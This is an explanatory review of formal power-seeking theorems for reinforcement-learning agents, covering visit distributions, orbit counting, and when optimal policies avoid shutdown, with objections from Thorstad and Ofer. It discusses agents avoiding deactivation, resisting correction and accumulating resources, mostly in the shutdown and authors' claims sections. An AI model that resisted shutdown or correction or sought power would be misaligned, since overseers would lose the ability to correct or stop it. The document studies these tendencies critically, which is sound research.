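A position's formal power can be much higher than the average reward an agent can get there. Suppose an agent is in the lobby with three rooms, which has a formal power of 3/4 under uniform rewards, and can't leave a room once inside. If the agent learns a room's reward only by going in, it has no choices left by the time it learns anything. Every agent, including AIXI, therefore averages 1/2 per step.

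If the agent can instead move freely between the rooms, it can try each one and then settle in the best. Over 100 steps, it would average 1/2 for the first three steps and 3/4 for the remaining 97, or about 0.74 overall. This is almost as good as knowing the rewards in advance.

The definitions therefore differ most for choices that the agent can't reverse. For patient agents, any large difference in formal power between states also comes from those choices. An agent that already knows its goal can make full use of a position with many irreversible options, but one that must learn its goal from experience may gain little from it.

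### Ability and willingness

Telling the agent the rewards in advance removes this difference but leaves another problem. Suppose the agent in the lobby sees the reward of each room before making its one irreversible choice. An agent that always serves the given goal picks the best room and averages 3/4. One that ignores the goal averages 1/2. One that tosses a coin each time to decide whether to serve the goal averages 5/8.

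Universal intelligence behaves the same way. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) considered an agent that randomly picks one of several other agents at the start of each interaction and acts as that agent throughout. They proved that the mixed agent's intelligence is the weighted average of the other agents' intelligence.

A middling score therefore has more than one explanation. An agent might always try to serve the given goal but have poor judgement. Suppose it can tell which room is worst but can't tell the other two apart, so it picks one of them at random. The best of three uniform draws averages 3/4 and the middle one averages 1/2, so this agent also averages 5/8, the same as the agent that judges the rooms perfectly and serves the goal half the time.

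A score of 1/2 is just as ambiguous. An agent that picks a room by rolling a die gets 1/2. So does an agent that always goes to the left room because it has some goal of its own there, even if it could overcome many kinds of obstacles to get there. The second agent is a goal pursuer, meaning a system that selects its actions because they serve some goal it has, but we can't tell it apart from the first by their average scores.

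Alexander and Hutter proved a general version of this result. They allowed negative rewards and chose a reference machine on which every environment is as complex as its mirror image, the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. Any agent that ignores rewards then has a universal intelligence of zero, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the mirror image.

An agent that always picks the worst room averages only 1/4, though it must judge the rooms just as accurately as one that always picks the best. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) similarly observes that a very low universal intelligence score is as hard to achieve as a very high one, since reversing the rewards turns one into the other. Alexander and Hutter compare a very low-scoring agent to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test. They suggest the absolute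 value of the score as an equally valid measure, which would reflect the ability to consistently obtain extreme rewards, whether high or low.

In the three-room case, the corresponding measure is the distance from 1/2.

| Agent | Average reward | Distance from 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best room | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Picks the best room half the time, otherwise ignores the goal | 5/8 | 1/8 |
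| Always tries, but can't tell the top two rooms apart | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| Always ignores the goal | 1/2 | 0 |
| Picks the best room half the time, otherwise the worst | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always picks the worst room | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Taking absolute values gives credit to a consistently contrary agent, but it doesn't separate ability from willingness in general. The agent that chooses at random between the best room and the worst identifies both correctly every time, yet its distance is the same as the die's.

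The pol function has this ambiguity too. If pol returns the best policy that the agent knows, then the agent that serves the goal half the time has a power of 3/4, which measures its ability. If pol returns the policy that the agent would actually follow, the same agent has a power of 5/8. Turner and colleagues mean the first, but the formula works with either. Someone who observes only the agent's average performance gets 5/8, and needs tests that separate the agent's ability from whether it pursues the goal to learn why the figure isn't higher.

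### Whose goals they are

Averaging over many goals doesn't attribute any of them to the system. The dock's power of 0.73 is an average over reward functions that the modeller drew from a distribution, and the robot in the dock may have none of them as its goal. In universal intelligence, the environment supplies the rewards. Legg and Hutter say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, but they made it part of the environment for simplicity.

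*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines a system's "adaptive reach" as its probability of success averaged over a distribution of environments. It makes the evaluator's role explicit by treating the criterion of success as a parameter. For an artificial system, the criterion may be a goal that someone else specifies.

A high average is good evidence that a system has broad ability, meaning that it can achieve many different goals when someone supplies them. It doesn't show that the system has a standing goal, one that guides its actions across situations without someone supplying it each time.

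On a contrary reading, attaining reward is itself the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter's own text supports this. They write that the agent's goal is simply to maximise the reward it receives, "so in a sense its goal is fixed", although what it must do to get reward varies between environments. Winning at chess and solving a puzzle are then both means to the same end. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any objective, but say its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

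*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that intelligence requires motivation. It argues that goal-driven action needs some ordering of perceptions as better or worse. That seems right, but the agent in the lobby can get its ordering from whoever posts the rewards. The paper allows for people giving a digital agent a complex goal, so its argument doesn't require the goal to originate with the agent.

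The contrary reading has more mathematical support. In the three-room case, an agent can average 3/4 only by serving the given goal essentially every time, so the ambiguity between ability and willingness disappears at the top of the scale. Alexander and colleagues also proved that, under weak technical conditions, a measure of average performance across environments is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to performance in one particular environment. Roughly, this environment first picks at random which of the others the agent will face, so one can describe broad success as success at a single task.

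AIXI is defined to take whatever action maximises expected reward, so for AIXI the contrary reading is correct by construction. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that AIXI also has an intrinsic drive to gain power. They study Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions. In their equations, an estimate called variational empowerment equals the agent's true empowerment minus a penalty for the gap between its predicted policy and the optimal one. This gap closes as Self-AIXI learns, and they conclude that the agent maximises empowerment.

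That conclusion doesn't follow from the equations. Closing the gap makes the estimate match the empowerment of the agent's present position, but it gives the agent no reason to move to a position with more empowerment. For instance, if the off state is the only one with a reward, the cleaning robot's optimal policy is to power down. A robot that predicts this policy perfectly has closed the gap, and it ends up with no empowerment.

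Unless an agent is AIXI, we can infer little from its high score about how it works. Legg and Hutter accept this in their reply to the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. They write that if such a machine had high universal intelligence, they wouldn't care whether it used a clever algorithm or a table. A measure that ignores an agent's inner workings can't show that the agent chooses its actions for the sake of reward.

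An agent with a nearly maximal universal intelligence score must take power-seeking actions in most simple environments where those actions are necessary for high reward, even if the agent is only a lookup table. But the score doesn't constrain actions that can't affect reward. Total reward can't exceed 1, so once an environment has given that much, nothing the agent does there can change its score. Two agents with the highest possible score could then behave differently, with one sitting still while the other takes over the building.

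Applying the contrary reading to a trained system therefore requires a further assumption about what the system learned. In a footnote to a later version of the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge assuming that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They consider this roughly true in some cases, such as chess when only winning is rewarded, and untrue in others.

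## How the theorems count reward functions

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a way to compare how many favour each option. Using a probability distribution over reward functions would make the answer depend on the distribution chosen. Turner and colleagues avoid this by starting from any reward function, shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each option. Their theorems give conditions under which, whatever the starting reward function, at least as many versions favour the option that leaves more possibilities open as favour the alternative.

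### Visit distributions

To compare what two options leave open, the 2021 paper describes everything an agent could do from a state without mentioning rewards. Its tool is the visit distribution, which records how much time an agent spends in each state under a given policy, with later steps counting for less. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$,

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}\right],$$

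where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with one entry per state: 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$, and 0 for all the others. The expectation matters only if moves have random results.

Suppose the cleaning robot goes from the dock to the kitchen at a discount rate of 0.9. It spends the first step in the dock, which counts as 1, and the next in the hall, which counts as 0.9. All later steps are in the kitchen and add up to 8.1. Its visit distribution is therefore 1 for the dock, 0.9 for the hall, 8.1 for the kitchen, and 0 for the office and the off state. The entries of any visit distribution add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

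A policy's value is found by multiplying each entry in its visit distribution by that state's reward and adding the results. If the kitchen's reward is 1 and the dock's and hall's are 0, the value is 8.1, as before. The visit distributions depend only on the environment and the discount rate, so the goal enters the calculation only when the entries are multiplied by the rewards.

Turner and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}(s)$ for the set of visit distributions available from $s$. The cleaning robot has three available from the dock, two from the hall and one from the off state.

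Turner and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s)$ for the non-dominated visit distributions, each of which is uniquely optimal for some reward function at some discount rate. They call the rest dominated. For example, suppose an agent can move between two neighbouring states and can stay in either. Alternating between them forever is dominated, because the agent does better to settle in the state with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, staying put is just as good.

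### Relabelled copies

One state offers at least as much as another if every visit distribution available from the other is also available from it. But two states usually lead to different places, so their sets of visit distributions have little or nothing in common. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the sets after relabelling, which means swapping the names of some pairs of states. If this turns every visit distribution in one set into a member of another set, the second set "contains a copy" of the first.

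In the left state of the three-state example, the agent can stay forever or alternate between it and the neighbouring state. In the right state, it can do either of those things or move to the neighbour and stay there. If the left and right states are swapped, along with their neighbours, staying on the left becomes staying on the right, and alternating on the left becomes alternating on the right. So the right state's set of options contains a copy of the left state's. The reverse is false, because the left state has no option that corresponds to moving to the neighbour and staying there.

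Timing must also match. A visit distribution records how soon the agent reaches each state, so relabelling cannot turn a one-step route into a two-step route.

### Orbits and "most"

One can also apply swaps to a reward function by exchanging which states get which rewards. The reward function's orbit is the set of all versions that rearranging its rewards can produce.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with a simplified Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, one to each.

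| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two of the six versions favour death and four favour survival. We can show that at least as many favour survival as death without listing all six. Exchanging the utilities of death and the cherry in any version where death is best makes the cherry best, so the new version favours survival. Different starting versions give different new versions, so each version that favours death is matched by its own version that favours survival. Exchanging death with the apple instead gives two more versions that favour survival, which brings the total to four.

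The general definition compares two quantities, $f_1$ and $f_2$. They might be the powers of two states, or the probabilities that each of two actions is optimal. Turner and colleagues write $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ when, for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions,

$$\left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right| \;\geq\; \left|\{\mathcal{D}' \in \text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}) : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\right|.$$

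The vertical bars mean "the number of". A single reward function is a special case of a distribution, with all the weight on that function. The comparison must hold in every orbit, so it applies even when the starting goal is unusual.

### Why the larger set never loses

The proofs generalise the swap of death and the cherry. Let $A$ be a smaller set of visit distributions and $B$ a larger set that contains a copy of $A$. Let $\phi$ be the swap that produces the copy, and let $b_A(R)$ be the best value that any visit distribution in $A$ achieves under reward function $R$.

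Relabeling the states in a visit distribution and the rewards in the same way leaves the value unchanged, because each entry is still paired with the same reward. The copy of $A$ inside $B$ therefore achieves the same values under the swapped rewards, $\phi R$, as $A$ does under $R$, so $b_A(R) \leq b_B(\phi R)$. Making the swap twice restores the original rewards, so applying this inequality to $\phi R$ gives $b_A(\phi R) \leq b_B(R)$.

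Now suppose that $R$ favours the smaller set, so that $b_B(R) < b_A(R)$. Putting the three inequalities together gives

$$b_A(\phi R) \;\leq\; b_B(R) \;<\; b_A(R) \;\leq\; b_B(\phi R).$$

The two ends of this chain show that the swapped reward function favours the larger set, $B$. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every version that favours $A$ has its own partner that favours $B$. The versions favouring $A$ therefore can't be in the majority.

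The theorems about optimality also require that the swap leave unchanged every alternative that is in neither $A$ nor $B$. An optimal action has to beat those alternatives too, and if the swap changed their values, one of them might become optimal.

### Four results

**States with more options have more power (Proposition 6.6).** If $\mathcal{F}(s)$ contains a copy of $\mathcal{F}_{\text{nd}}(s')$, then at every discount rate from 0 to 1,

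$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s',\gamma).$$

This covers every distribution whose rewards stay within some bounds. The right state and the left state meet the condition. For example, suppose the left state and its neighbour each have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0. The left state then has more power, but swapping the rewards between the two sides gives the right state more.

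**Keeping options open tends to be optimal (Proposition 6.9).** This result compares two actions, $a$ and $a'$, at the same state $s$. The basic condition is that the visit distributions that begin with $a$ contain a copy of those that begin with $a'$. If the agent also can't return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much expected power as $a'$ for most distributions. The conclusion about optimality has a different extra condition: the agent must be unable to reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ except by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at $s$. Then, at every discount rate from 0 to 1,

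$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma),$$

where $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal when one draws the reward function from $\mathcal{D}$.

A robot at a junction can take the left door to a lobby with two rooms or the right door to a lobby with three. It can't go back through a door, and it can't leave a room once inside. Swapping the two lobbies, and the two left-hand rooms with two of the right-hand ones, gives the required copy. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight versions, one for each state that could hold the reward. The robot should go right in the four versions where the reward is in the right-hand lobby or one of its rooms, and left in the three where it is on the left. The doors tie when the reward is at the junction, so the right door is better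 in only one more version than the left.

**Average-optimal policies tend towards larger sets of long-run outcomes (Theorem 6.13).** The copies that Proposition 6.9 needs are hard to find, because they must match step for step. Turner and colleagues get a more widely applicable result by ignoring the journey. They consider policies that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, so that nothing the agent passes through on the way makes any difference. What counts is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. They call a list of these shares a recurrent state distribution, and write $\text{RSD}(s)$ for all those available from $s$:

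$$\text{RSD}(s) = \left\{\lim_{\gamma\to1}(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) \;\middle|\; \pi \text{ is a policy}\right\}.$$

From the dock, the cleaning robot has three long-run outcomes: all its time in the kitchen, all in the office, or all in the off state. An agent that alternates between two states forever has a long-run outcome of half its time in each.

Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run outcomes available from the same state. The theorem has two conditions. First, $D$ must contain a copy of $D'$. Second, the outcomes in $D$ and $D'$ must share no states with any other non-dominated outcome. Then

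$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D,\text{average}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D',\text{average}),$$

where each side is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in that set. For instance, if a robot can stop anywhere in three identical rooms, most versions of any reward function favour ending up somewhere in the first two rooms over ending up in the third. Many environments used in reinforcement learning have this kind of regularity, as Turner and colleagues point out.

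The theorem describes where the agent ends up, not which actions take it there. Knowing the destination is enough to identify the action at a fork where one action leads to $D$, another leads to $D'$, and the two sets don't overlap. Elsewhere it may not be enough, and in some environments the action that leads to more power is a detour for most reward functions.

**Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given single state (Corollary 6.14).** Suppose that, from $s$, the agent can get to state $x$ and stay there forever, and can do the same with at least one other state. Then

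$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\text{RSD}(s)\setminus\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\text{average}) \;\geq_{\text{most}}\; \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(\{\mathbf{e}_x\},\text{average}).$$

The left side covers every long-run outcome except staying in $x$. The proof swaps $x$ with the other state and applies Theorem 6.13. Since every outcome is on one side or the other, the second condition holds automatically.

All four results also have a stricter form. If the larger side has a non-dominated option that isn't part of the copy, the reverse "most" statement is false, so in at least one orbit, more reward functions favor the larger side than the smaller one. Other orbits may still be tied. For Propositions 6.6 and 6.9, the stricter form applies only at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

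### From one state among many to avoiding shutdown

Corollary 6.14 doesn't mention shutdown, and it applies equally to a robot that idles in the centre of a room. For most versions of any reward function, staying on that spot forever is not the best plan, though the robot may well pass over it on its way elsewhere.

An agent can't leave a terminal state, so if the best policy ends up anywhere else, it must never enter that state. If shutdown is a terminal state, as it is for the cleaning robot, a tendency to end up elsewhere is a tendency to avoid shutdown.

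Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, in a position where a ghost is just to the player's left. They keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score, so a reward function can assign any number to any screen. If the player goes left, the ghost kills Pac-Man and the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final screen. This is the only long-run outcome of going left, while thousands of others are reachable by going another way. By Corollary 6.14, most versions of any reward function favour ending up somewhere other than that "game over" screen. The player can't leave that screen after reaching it, and so tends not to go left.

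This shows a tendency to avoid dying now. Each "game over" state preserves the final screen, so a death in another corner of the maze is a different state and counts among the alternatives. Many of the outcomes still available after staying alive are later deaths. The corollary applies to each of those deaths too, since each is only one state among thousands.

When only the long run matters for the cleaning robot, most versions of any reward function favour some outcome other than being off, and most also favour some outcome other than being in the kitchen. Only a minority favour being off because the theorem compares it with all the other outcomes combined.

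### What the count delivers

"Most" here means a weak majority, so ties are allowed. If every state in the world with the two lobbies has a reward of 1, except one with 0, there are eight versions. The version with the 0 in the left-hand lobby favours the right door, one other favours the left door, and six are ties, which is enough to satisfy the definition. The 2021 theorems don't guarantee a larger majority when one side has many more options, and Turner and colleagues left open whether a million suitable swaps would make the tendency stronger than one would. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that several swaps can guarantee a larger majority if their results don't overlap, as with the two-to-one majority for survival in the table. They also extended the argument to agents that don't choose optimally.

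Each result also compares only two outcomes at a time. In the table, the cherry has a higher utility than death in three of the six versions, and the apple has a higher utility than the cherry in three, so both comparisons satisfy the definition of "most". But only one of the six versions ranks the apple first, the cherry second and death last, because the two comparisons don't always hold in the same versions.

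A more serious limitation is that the count gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, adding that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others. Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 3 and nothing else above 2. Most permutations of its values would favour staying on, but the agent acts on the values it has. We can learn about such agents from the count only if we know that they could easily have ended up with the permuted values instead.

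Thorstad doubts this and gives a human example. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her might value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make this person a robber, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have become one. If the options also include blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four acts make some crime the best choice, up from one of two. Adding crimes to the list doesn't make the person more likely to commit one.

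This seems right as an account of what the count leaves out. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also reads the theorems as statements about tendencies across possible goals, not as facts about any fixed agent. But the count does become a probability if someone's beliefs about an agent's reward function treat all states alike, so that permuting the states leaves those beliefs unchanged. The orbit of those beliefs then has only one member, so a claim about most of the orbit must be true of that member. Someone with such beliefs about an agent in the Pac-Man position should think the best long-run outcome is at least as likely to lie elsewhere as to be immediate death. Independent, identically distributed rewards, such as the uniform ones used to calculate the robot's power, satisfy this assumption. It is much harder to defend for a system that someone designed and trained for a purpose, because people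 rarely treat "switched off when asked" and "still running" as interchangeable.

### The gap between average and discounted reward

Turner and colleagues prove the shutdown-avoidance result in this general form only for average reward. Proposition 6.9 covers discounted reward but requires a step-for-step copy. The cleaning robot doesn't have one, because it can be off in one step but needs two to reach a room.

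The difference can change the result. Suppose two of the robot's five states have a reward of 1, one has 0.95, and two have 0. There are 30 ways to arrange these rewards.

| What the robot maximises | Versions that favour the hall | Versions that favour powering down | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward, rate 0.9 | 14 | 16 | 0 |
| Discounted reward, rate 0.99 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Average reward | 17 | 7 | 6 |

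At a discount rate of 0.9, powering down is optimal if the off state has one of the 1s, because the robot can collect 1 per step immediately and forever. Going through the hall yields less, since the hall and the room beyond it can't both have a reward of 1. When only the average reward counts, a low reward in the hall makes no difference, so some of these cases become ties.

A higher discount rate removes the problem for these particular rewards, but at any rate strictly between 0 and 1, moving the 0.95 close enough to 1 brings it back. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the robot's world doesn't meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9. But the average-reward result can't be applied to a discounted agent without further argument. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between the two cases to future work, though they do prove a link for power: if an action leads to strictly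 more power than another when the discount rate is 1, it also does so at rates close enough to 1.

### How its authors describe the result

The 2021 paper describes its results more boldly in its discussion section than in its conclusion. The discussion says that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjectures that, at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. No theorem in the paper covers that conjecture. The conclusion says that the results don't mathematically prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, since real tasks and learned policies rarely meet the theorems' assumptions.

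Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the same theorems but goes further. Its abstract presents them as evidence that an AI agent "would very probably resist correction", because most of the goals it could have conflict with human ones. The theorems alone can't support "very probably", since they guarantee only a majority that may be no better than a tie, among permutations that nobody has shown to be equally likely.

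## Checking whether an environment meets the conditions

The theorems apply only to environments with the right structure, so using one requires examining a particular choice in a particular environment. Most of the conditions concern whether the agent can undo the choice, whether the two branches lead to separate outcomes, whether one branch contains a copy of the other, and whether randomness breaks that match. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an environment that fails one may still show the tendency, but it takes a direct count to find out.

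### Can the agent undo the choice?

At the robot's junction, the left door leads to a lobby and two rooms, and the right door leads to a lobby and three rooms. With one-way doors, the left lobby has a power of 2/3 under uniform rewards and the right lobby has a power of 3/4. If the robot can walk back through every door, the lobbies are two steps apart, so at a discount rate of 0.99 their powers differ by at most 0.02, and a robot that takes the wrong door loses almost nothing.

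For its claim about power, Proposition 6.9 requires only that the agent can't return after taking the action with fewer options. The other action can be reversible. Suppose that from the hall, the cleaning robot can only wait there or go back to the dock. Swapping the hall with the off state turns "power down" into "go to the hall and stay there". The hall branch therefore contains a copy of the shutdown branch, and the proposition applies even though the robot can leave the hall again.

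The claim about optimal actions has a stricter condition, which fails if the agent can undo one of the two actions and also has a third action that leads somewhere else. Turner and colleagues' vase example has this problem. A robot that steps left, away from the vase, can step back and then go right, and it could also have gone right from the start. Turner and colleagues write that the proposition "suggests" that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. That conclusion is plausible, but the proposition doesn't prove it for a robot that moves freely.

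### Do the branches lead to separate outcomes?

If the agent can reach the same outcome through either action, knowing where it should end up doesn't tell us which action it should take. Turner and colleagues use an environment like this to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power. For a very patient agent with uniform rewards, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and going north-east to one with a power of 2/3. Yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

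A building with a workshop, a hall and a kitchen gives the same numbers. The robot can first go north to the workshop or north-east to the hall. From the workshop it can go on to the hall, and from the hall to the kitchen. It can stay in any of the three but can't turn back. The workshop's power is the expected maximum of three draws, and the hall's is the expected maximum of two. But north is the right first move only if the workshop has the highest reward, because going through the workshop gets the robot to the hall or the kitchen a step later.

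| Place with the highest reward | Share of reward functions | Average long-run reward after north | Average long-run reward after north-east | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | North |
| Hall or kitchen | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | North-east, because it is a step faster |

North-east is optimal twice as often as north, but its average advantage per step shrinks to zero as the future gets longer. When north is optimal, its advantage averages 1/4 per step forever. Power depends on the size of these advantages, so north-east scores $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and north scores 3/4. The probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is best. Turner and colleagues compare the difference between power and this probability to the difference between a mean and a median.

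Turner, under the username TurnTrout (2019), tells the same story with careers in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career and still attend college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power, but if every way of rewarding careers is equally likely, going straight to college is optimal two-thirds of the time. Rohin Shah suggested the story after he and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with Turner's interpretation of an earlier theorem. Turner concludes that it can't be proved that agents always seek the most powerful states, because a powerful state may be too far out of the way.

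*From single choice to successive choices* shows that shared outcomes can also strengthen a tendency when an agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose a robot in a corridor must pass three off switches to reach a room, and only its final state matters. Rewards are independent and identically distributed across the possible final states. If each switch leads to a different off state, the robot has four possible outcomes, and going to the room is optimal for a quarter of reward functions. If all three switches lead to the same off state, it has only two outcomes, and going to the room is optimal for half of reward functions. Passing the first two switches is then optimal for every reward function, because a robot that does best by being off can still use the last switch.

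### Does one branch contain a copy of the other?

Theorem 6.13 doesn't always apply when one branch has more options than another. Suppose the left door leads to a ring of three cells that the robot must keep circling, and the right door leads to a hundred rooms, any of which it can stay in. The only long-run outcome on the left is that the robot spends a third of its time in each cell. No outcome on the right has that form, and relabelling states can't create one, so the theorem doesn't cover this choice.

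We can show by counting that the tendency is strong, even though the theorem can't establish it. If we take any version of a reward function for which circling beats every room, and swap the highest reward in the ring with the reward of one room, that room now beats the ring. There are a hundred rooms, and each resulting version could have come from at most three originals, one for each cell in the ring. So at least 33 times as many versions favour the rooms as favour the ring.

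A ring causes no difficulty if the robot can stop in every one of its cells, because circling is then a dominated outcome and the user can leave it out under the theorem.

The relabelling must also consist of swaps between pairs of states. In the building with the workshop, suppose we relabel the hall as the workshop, the kitchen as the hall, and the workshop as the kitchen. Every north-east route then becomes a north route. If this counted as a copy, Proposition 6.9 would wrongly imply that north tends to be optimal. It doesn't count, because the proof needs a relabelling that restores the original labels when applied twice, and this one has to be applied three times.

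### Does chance spoil the match?

Relabelling moves probabilities from one state to another but can't change them, so any probability on the smaller branch must reappear exactly on the larger one. In the comments on *From single choice to successive choices*, Ofer gives the example of an action that causes immediate death with probability 0.7515746. If that number doesn't appear on the other branch, no relabelling will work.

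The failure may be harmless in this example. A gamble is never worth more than its best outcome, so if the other branch has enough outcomes that the agent can choose and reach with certainty, a count like the one for the ring still gives the expected majority.

Chance on the larger branch is more serious, because it can reverse the conclusion. In one example, the left door always leads to one room. The right door leads to a choice of three rooms, but with a 10% chance that the floor gives way on the journey, dropping the robot permanently into one of ten equally likely cellars. One of these 14 places has a reward of 0, the others have a reward of 1, and only the long run matters.

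| Place with reward 0 | Number of versions | Value of left door | Value of right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cellar | 10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| The left-hand room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A right-hand room | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Ten versions favour the door with a single room behind it, and only one favours the door with more options.

Turner replied to Ofer that environments that "almost" have the right symmetries should also "almost" obey the theorems. Turner gave a quick sketch of the argument, in which a small change in the visit distributions should only slightly change how often an action is optimal under uniform rewards. The cellar example is consistent with this, since adding the cellars reduces how often the right door is optimal under uniform rewards from 75% to 72.5%. However, the guarantee for every orbit no longer holds once the cellars are added.

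A small chance of permanent breakdown limits the long-run results even more. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance at every step of failing and entering the off state, it will certainly end up there eventually, whatever it does. Being off is then the only long-run outcome, so all policies have the same average reward, and there is no second outcome to compare using Theorem 6.13 or Corollary 6.14. The policies would still differ in discounted reward, but the results for discounted reward need step-for-step copies.

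### How much the objection from chance and cycles proves

Ofer objects more broadly that the theorems generally don't apply to environments with random transitions, may not apply when the agent can move in cycles, and don't apply in states where the agent can take a reversible action. Ofer also complains that the paper and related posts didn't adequately explain these limits.

According to the paper, its theorems "apply to stochastic environments", and according to its abstract, the required symmetries exist in many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent. But irregular randomness can make the similarity requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, according to the discussion section, which leaves "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

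Ofer is mostly right about randomness. The proofs don't exclude it, so the paper's statement is correct, but a realistically noisy environment will seldom contain an exact match. The objections about cycles and reversible actions are too strong as general rules, because the hall that the robot can leave and the ring where it can stop both satisfy the relevant conditions.

Corollary 6.14 has the weakest requirements. The agent needs only two states that it can reach with certainty and then stay in, however random the rest of the environment is. Pac-Man meets this condition near an imminent death because, as Ofer points out, the ghosts move at random only in "blue mode", when they can't kill the player. Ofer fairly calls this an arbitrary quirk of the game, and an environment without such a quirk would need its own check.

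### Dreamland

An environment may pass every check only because of how the modeller divided it into states. Thorstad makes this point with a world that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The same theorem that was used to show a tendency to stay on now implies that most versions of any reward function favour entering Dreamland. Dreamland's states can be harmless, such as different stages of counting sheep.

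Suppose eight Dreamland states replace the off state in the cleaning robot's world, and the robot can stay in any of them. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, the chance that the best long-run outcome lies outside the two rooms rises from 1/3 to 4/5.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can easily remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar these states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer but says it abandons the counting argument. If a large network of sheep-counting states deserves no more weight than one state, we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

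The conclusion seems easier to accept than Thorstad suggests, because accepting it wouldn't give designers a reliable safety measure. A particular agent may place no value on counting sheep. The other answer gives up counting states, but it could still count other things.

### Goals that depend on features

Most goals that people would specify don't give every state an unrelated reward. The usual score in Pac-Man, for instance, depends on what the player eats. Turner has therefore studied reward functions that depend only on certain features of a state, with a weight for each feature. One then permutes the weights instead of the rewards of individual states.

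If all the Dreamland states share one feature, "counting sheep", and no other feature distinguishes them, they count as a single outcome. If the kitchen and the office each have their own feature, the robot again has three possible outcomes, two of which require it to stay out of Dreamland. This answers Thorstad's objection that the counting argument must be abandoned, but the result now depends on which features a goal can include.

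The tendency can be stronger when reward depends only on certain features of each state. In one of Turner's examples, the left branch leads to two final states and the right branch to three, and counting states shows only that at least half of the versions of the reward function favour going right. If reward depends only on the shape in each state, and the right branch has two shapes that the left lacks while the left has only one that the right lacks, then at least two-thirds of the versions favour going right.

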